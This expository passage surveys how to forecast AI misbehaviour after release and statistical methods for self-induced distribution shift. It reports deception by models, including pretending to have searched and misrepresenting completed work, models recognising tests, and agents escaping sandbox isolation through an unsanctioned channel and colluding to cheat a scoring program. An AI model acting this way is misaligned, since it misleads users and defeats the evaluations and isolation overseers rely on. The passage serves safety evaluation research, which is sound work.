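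Position can matter much less for advertisements than for ordinary search results. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search advertisements, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's average. In the browser experiment, the same search result got 79% more clicks in first place than in second, so using that figure to forecast the effect of moving an advertisement would have given a far too high estimate.

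### Forecasts made before a model's release

Developers can test a forecast of how often a new language model will misbehave by measuring the rate after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took conversations with the previous model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded these replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader checked replies from real use.

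The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, and OpenAI's usual tests did so in 7. These cases were the behaviours that both methods covered and whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The usual tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so, like the tests in SEABench, they come from a search for failures.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results on conventional tests are not exchangeable with its later results in real use.

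Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Repeating the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because some behaviours are much more common than others in every model.

The strictest test was for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the measured rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer than this assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods, because they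 don't know before the release which rates will change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method did better at detecting the behaviour. An automated review of simulated replies would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

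Williams and colleagues also examined two sources of error. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release, instead of conversations with GPT-5.2, to measure the effect of the change in conversations. They compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's real ones to see how much the simulation distorted the results. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, which used different software from the real service. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

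This is the closest the study comes to measuring self-induced shift, but it doesn't show that the new model caused the change. Conversations also differ between releases because of the season, the news, and new kinds of users. Each conversation also includes the earlier model's replies, so the later conversations differ partly because another model helped write them. OpenAI could separate these causes by randomly keeping some users on the old model for a while after each release.

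Rates also changed while the same model was in use. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more within one release than it changed from one release to the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the model's standing instructions during a release, so the variation within a release doesn't come only from changes in users. Still, a forecast that was correct for the first week could be wrong a month later, even without a new model.

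Forecasts were less accurate when Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. The conversations' age can't be the only reason, since WildChat's users had agreed to publish their conversations and may have avoided sensitive topics.

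*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) identified six behaviours related to agents, including misrepresenting completed work and promising to do tasks in the background. Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools, so it has few examples of the situations in which these behaviours arise.

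Forecasting an agent's behaviour also requires simulating the files and websites it acts on. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, its coding agent. A language model invented the tools' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model tried to tell real work from simulated work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these resources. The simulation therefore looks realistic, which a good forecast requires, but the test doesn't measure how close forecast rates of behaviour will be to the rates observed later.

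### Agents that influence one another

Both the simulated and the measured rates treat each conversation as independent, but agents that work at the same time may not be. Runs that share a discovery are not independent, just as jobs that rely on one faulty memory are not. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Between July 7 and 13, 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel, although they ran in separate sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout their test, and they then cooperated for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

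A standard formula shows how much information this can cost. If the outcomes of any two of n runs have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. The n runs are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs for estimating the average. With n = 1,200 and a correlation of just 0.01, this effective sample size is about 92. If 10% of the runs failed, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points instead of 1.7. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 runs would be worth only about ten.

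Adding more runs to the same group barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. At a correlation of 0.1, even a million runs give no more information than ten independent ones. The correlation is also hard to estimate from one group, because something that affects every agent equally creates no differences between them.

Several isolated groups of agents provide much more information than one group. If evaluators divide 1,200 agents into 12 groups of 100, and the correlation between agents is 0.1 within each group but zero between groups, each group provides about as much information as nine independent runs, and all 12 provide about as much as 110. Differences between the groups also show how strongly the agents within them influence one another. But if agents can communicate across groups, as they did between sandboxes in July,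 the 12 groups may provide little more information than one group.

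## Tests of forecasting methods built for self-induced shift

Randomised trials and isolated groups of agents can show how much a system changes its own data, but a forecaster often has to issue the next forecast without either. Statisticians have developed several methods for this situation, most of which extend split conformal prediction, whose guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. Some methods correct the forecasts as errors come in, while others limit how far the system may change.

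### Adjusting the range after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the permitted miss rate vary from step to step. The forecaster builds each prediction set as if a miss rate of α_t were acceptable, observes the outcome, and then sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the forecaster's target long-run miss rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.05 points, which narrows the next set, so nine hits undo one miss.

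After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Over 1,000 steps starting from α₁ = 10%, the bound is 0.905/5, or 18.1 percentage points. A miss rate of 28% would satisfy it, so the bound only weakly constrains the miss rate over the first 1,000 forecasts. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 1.8 points.

The proof gives a tighter limit on excess misses. If α_t falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so the next forecast can't miss and α_t rises. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next forecast must miss and α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over 1,000 steps, exactly 100 misses would bring α_t back to 0.1, and each further miss in place of a hit lowers it by 0.005. After 21 further misses it reaches −0.005, the bottom of its range, so there can be at most 121 misses.

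This argument applies however the outcomes arise, including when they depend on the system's earlier predictions, its updates, or the prediction set itself. The bound holds even if an opponent sees each set before choosing the outcome.

However, such an opponent can make the forecasts useless by choosing an outcome outside the set whenever the set excludes anything. α_t then falls to about 0, and each miss is followed by about nine sets that include every possible outcome. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but every set that excludes any outcome is wrong. The guarantee is therefore compatible with Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof that informative coverage at equilibrium can be impossible under strong feedback.

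Errors can also cluster. After 400 hits in a row, α_t has risen from 10% to 30%, and the method could then miss 67 times in a row before its sets included every possible outcome. A larger step size makes the method respond faster. At γ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 steps is 1.9 points instead of 18.1, but three misses in a row can widen a 90% range to include every possible outcome. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

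Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. They refitted a standard volatility model each day to the previous 1,250 trading days, and compared adaptive ranges with ranges that kept α_t at 10%. Over windows of 500 days, the adaptive ranges' coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. The fixed ranges failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The main comparison covers four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

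The shifts in this test had outside causes, since one analyst's volatility ranges don't move the market. The proof also covers self-induced shift, but the test doesn't show how wide the ranges become when people react to them. Every outcome in the stock market is also known within a day, whereas a bank gets no outcome for an applicant it rejects, so it can't make the update or count a miss.

### Reweighting past cases

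The designers of a system that chooses its own cases often know how it chooses them. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) used this knowledge to correct the forecast before the outcome is known. They call the setting feedback covariate shift, because the model's data affect which inputs come next but not how inputs relate to outcomes.

As with the heads and tails levels earlier, each past case's weight is its probability under the new way of choosing cases divided by its probability under the old one. For example, a laboratory has measured 100 molecules, 80 from family A and 20 from family B, in the proportions in which it drew them. A model trained on separate data now proposes molecules mostly from family B:

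| Family | Chance under the old choice | Chance under the new choice | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| B | 20% | 80% | 4 |

Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width of a 90% range at the 91st smallest error. If the model's errors on family B are all larger than its errors on family A, this is the 11th smallest of the 20 errors on B. The range then covers only about 52% of new molecules from B, and about 62% of the molecules the model now proposes.

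If the next molecule comes from B, the weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 + 4 = 104. The last 4 is the new molecule's own weight. Its error is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. The range must extend to the error at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of 104. That error is the 19th smallest on B, so the range covers about 90% of new molecules from that family.

The correction breaks down when too few of the data are relevant. With only one past molecule in 100 from family B, each case from B would have a weight of 80, and the new molecule would account for 44% of the total. A 90% range can leave out only 10% of the weight, so it would have to include every possible value. If the old choice could never have produced a molecule from B, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the theorem would not apply.

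The weights are more complicated when the same data are used to train the model and calibrate its ranges. For each possible outcome of the new case, the method temporarily adds the case with that outcome to the data. Then, for each case in the enlarged data, it computes how likely a model trained on all the other cases would have been to choose that case. With 96 past cases and the 111 candidate outcomes that Fannjiang and colleagues used, this could mean training 10,767 models. For some simple models, a shortcut reduces the number to 97.

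One test of the method used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness was already known. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, a model learned from 96, 192 or 384 variants and then chose a new one, favouring those it predicted to be bright. For blue fluorescence, the method's predicted ranges contained the true brightness in at most 92.4% of trials in any setting, against a target of 90%, so they were hardly wider than necessary. But when the model had little data and strongly favoured high predictions, many ranges included every brightness in the dataset.

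A second test used about 8.5 million variants of a virus shell protein. Coverage stayed close to 90% however strongly the design procedure favoured high predictions. But at the strongest setting, more than 17% of the sets were infinite. An infinite set always contains the true value, so the finite sets needed to contain it only about 88% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%. Fannjiang and colleagues treat infinite sets as a useful warning that the designs have moved too far from the data, and suggest choosing a milder setting.

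Prinster and colleagues extended the weights to systems that choose cases repeatedly, with each choice depending on all the earlier results. In principle, their theorem covers any process for which one can calculate the probability of the data in every possible order, but the exact weights require a lot of computation. With 32 initial cases and ten further choices, they involve about five thousand trillion terms. Using only the last three choices reduces this to 68,880.

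In an experiment with ten rounds of protein design using a neural network, this approximation kept coverage on target when the weights accounted for the last three or four choices. Ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step weights fell short. Some of the ranges were again infinitely wide. In another experiment, a model chose which examples to have labelled, and the three-step weights kept their coverage for 70 rounds.

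Adaptive conformal inference lost coverage in the labelling experiment, which its guarantee allows. With the step size and target in the stock example, the method is meant to miss seven of 70 forecasts but can miss up to 28 without violating the guarantee. Reweighting is therefore more useful for a short run of costly experiments, provided that the designers know the selection probabilities. Reweighting does not help when a prediction changes the outcome itself, as when a hospital acts on a warning.

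### Lowering a threshold in small steps

An institution whose decisions change people's behaviour can start from a safe rule and relax it gradually. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for rules with a single threshold λ, where a higher λ is more cautious. Its example is a lender whose software approves low-risk applications and sends the rest to human reviewers. The loss is the share of applications that the software approves and that end in serious delinquency. At λ = 1 the software approves nobody, so the loss is zero.

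The lender repeats the following steps:

1. Deploy the current threshold and collect a fresh sample of outcomes.
2. For each lower threshold, calculate the loss it would have had on this sample.
3. Add an allowance for sampling error, plus τ times the size of the proposed change in the threshold.
4. Move to the lowest threshold for which the total stays within the permitted loss. Stop when the remaining improvement is small.

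The τ term is a reserve for people's reaction to the change. If the permitted loss is 30%, the sampling allowance is 3 percentage points and τ is 1.5, the first move can be at most 0.27/1.5 = 0.18, even if the sample contains no losses. At the new threshold of 0.82, the lender collects data that already include people's reaction to the first move, so it needs a reserve only for the next move. If the loss at 0.82 is 10%, the second move can be at most 0.11.

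With a probability the lender chooses, every threshold along the way stays within the permitted loss, and the last one is not much more cautious than necessary. This guarantee holds only if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, which here is how far the distribution of losses moves per unit of change in the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, which is reasonable but leaves the hardest part of the forecast to judgement. The theory also assumes that people respond fully to each threshold before the lender collects its sample. If borrowers adjust slowly, as in the model by Brown and colleagues, each check would miss part of their reaction.

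Li and colleagues tested the procedure on a public credit dataset with simulated applicants, who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 and did so whenever that was enough for automatic approval. Each round used 2,000 outcomes. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the procedure kept the loss within its 30% limit when τ was at least 1.38 and for some smaller values, including 0.5. Larger values of τ slowed the procedure because they made each move smaller.

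The limit was lenient because half of the people in the sample had a serious delinquency, so a loss of 30% of all applications means automatically approving 60% of the bad ones. The simulation also showed what every applicant would have done, which a real lender would not know.

In a second simulation, with a more realistic delinquency rate of 6.4%, Li and colleagues controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses. They needed 10,000 outcomes per round because most borrowers repay, and those outcomes provide little information about the largest losses.

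### Checking an update before deployment

Engineers who design controllers for machines have a similar problem. A controller often relies on an imperfect model of the machine, so engineers measure the model's errors and add a safety margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a safe controller unsafe.

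In their example, a system is safe while its position x is at least 0, and it starts somewhere between 0 and 1. The model predicts that a positive control signal increases x, but it actually decreases x. The old controller always sends a signal of −0.3, which raises x, so the system stays safe. The engineers measure the model's errors under this controller and calculate a margin that covers 90% of them. The new controller uses this margin to keep the predicted position further from danger, so it sends a positive signal, and the system leaves the safe region every time. The margin was meant to make the change of controller safe, but the change reduces the margin's coverage from 90% to zero.

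The proposed repair adds a reserve for the update. Let r be the current margin, q the margin that fresh data under the current controller would call for, and κ a limit on how much the model's largest error can change per unit of change in the margin. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

If r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.2, the smallest such margin is 1.25. Fresh data alone would give a margin of 1.2, and the extra 0.05 covers the effect of raising the margin from 1 to 1.25. The new margin gives a high-probability guarantee for the next controller before anyone runs it. After deploying that controller, the engineers collect new data and repeat the calculation.

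The reserve shrinks as the margin settles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the margin approaches a stable value, apart from sampling error, if κ is below 1/3. The guarantee requires a valid limit on how the error can change, and the limit from their general formula grows exponentially with how long the controller runs. For long tasks, the calculated reserve may therefore be far larger than necessary.

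Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the update directly. They begin with a safe policy, whose risk is acceptable, and a new policy that may perform better. For each action, they cap the new policy's probability at β times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. As β increases, the resulting policy moves from the safe policy to the new one.

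For instance, suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, while the new policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time. At β = 2, both capped values are 0.2, so the resulting policy chooses each action half the time. If A causes a violation in 2% of cases and B in 20%, this policy's violation rate is 11%. To stay within a limit of 10%, β can be at most 1.6, at which point the policy chooses B about 44% of the time.

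The two violation rates are unknown in practice, so the method estimates the risk by reweighting past cases and adds an allowance for the next case. It starts from a small β and increases it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. This order matters because picking whichever policy looks safest on the old data would favour policies whose risk had been underestimated. The guarantee applies to the average violation rate, with an extra term for how much β could change if one past case were different. It also requires each action to have the same effects as before.

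One of the experiments comes fairly close to a self-updating agent. Prinster and colleagues had a 14-million-parameter language model improve sequences of 32 symbols, a synthetic version of a molecular design problem. In each round, the model proposed sequences, an external program scored them, and the researchers trained the model further on the results. Without a limit, the share of invalid sequences quickly rose above 80%. The method kept this share under control while the sequences continued to improve.

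Some of the controlled runs found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled ones, probably because they wasted fewer attempts. But this happened with limits above 60%, which would be far too high for most safety uses. The experiment also used approximate weights, because calculating the exact ones took too much computation, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

### Recalibrating during training

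The simplest response to an update is to calibrate again. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) do this in *C-GRPO* while training a language model by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, and a calibrated threshold determines when it has produced enough answers. At a fixed interval of training steps, they have the current model answer a separate set of questions and calculate new thresholds from the results.

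The coverage theorem assumes a fixed model, so it applies only to the model as it was at the last recalibration. The guaranteed coverage also changes during training. When the model solves only about 40% of the calibration questions, the target is about 35%.

On six benchmarks, the method reduced the number of training answers by 49–70% without lowering accuracy. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't measure how quickly a threshold becomes out of date. One could measure that by checking the old threshold's coverage on fresh answers just before replacing it.

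### Testing whether a forecast has expired

A forecaster can also keep a forecast until the evidence counts against it. Checking a 95% interval after every job doesn't work well, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests allow continuous checking. Prinster and colleagues recommend one kind, conformal martingales, for detecting changes in the situations an agent faces.

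These tests work like a series of bets against the forecast. For example, to test a forecast that an agent will fail at most 1% of its jobs, an imaginary gambler starts with $1, triples their money after each failure, and keeps 97/99 of it (about 98%) after each success. If every job has a 1% chance of failure, the bets are fair, since 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the forecast no longer holds.

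A conformal martingale tracks the winnings from bets on the rank of each new error, rather than on failures. If errors are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so repeated wins from betting on high ranks are evidence that errors are getting worse.

The bets on failures remain fair even if jobs influence one another, as long as each job's chance of failure, given everything that has happened so far, is 1%. If the chance is lower, the bets are unfavourable to the gambler. The test therefore works for self-induced shift, but it can't identify the cause of a change.

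The test also takes time to detect a change. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the gambler needs about 230 jobs to reach $20, typically after about seven failures. If the rate rises only after 1,000 jobs at 1%, the gambler has lost almost everything by then and needs about 930 more jobs. Restarting the test regularly avoids this extra delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What each method requires

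| Method | What must be known | What must be observed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Nothing about the shift | Every outcome, soon after the forecast | The average over a long run, with no promise for the next forecast |
| Weighted conformal prediction | How likely the old and new policies are to choose each case | Outcomes of past cases | The next forecast, on average, before its outcome arrives |
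| Performative risk control | A safe threshold and a limit on people's reactions | Fresh outcomes at each threshold | Every threshold, before deployment |
| Safety margins with a reserve | A limit on how updates change the model's errors | Fresh runs of the current controller | The next controller, before deployment |
| Conformal policy control | A safe policy and the probability of each action | Outcomes under earlier policies | The next policy's average risk, before deployment |
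| Periodic recalibration | Nothing about the shift | Fresh outcomes from the current model | The model as it was when recalibrated |
| Sequential test | The forecast to test | Outcomes as they arrive | The rate of false alarms, with a signal only after a change |

Methods that offer a guarantee before deployment require either a limit on the size of the shift or knowledge of how the system chooses. Adaptive conformal inference requires neither, but it adjusts to a shift only by making errors. Its guarantee applies to the long-run average error rate, which offers little protection when a single error would be disastrous.

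The experiments on stocks, proteins, loans and language models did not include self-play, or agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions or tools. KataGo forecast a 99% chance of winning in games it then lost to adversaries, and those forecasts suggest how the methods might do in self-play. A sequential test would quickly reject them, because the gambler above would reach $27 after three straight defeats. Adaptive conformal inference, with the settings from the stock test, might need up to 23 defeats before its forecasts allowed for a loss.

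For self-modifying agents, conformal policy control looks like the most promising method, because a language model's output probabilities are available to its developers. But those probabilities multiply over a long task. If an update makes each of 100 successive actions 10% more likely, the whole sequence becomes almost 14,000 times as likely, and a few past cases weighted by such large ratios of new to old probability would dominate the estimate of risk. Capping the ratio prevents this, but it also keeps the agent close to its old behaviour. If the agent has changed its tools as well, the same action may have different consequences, and the old outcomes no longer show how risky that action is.
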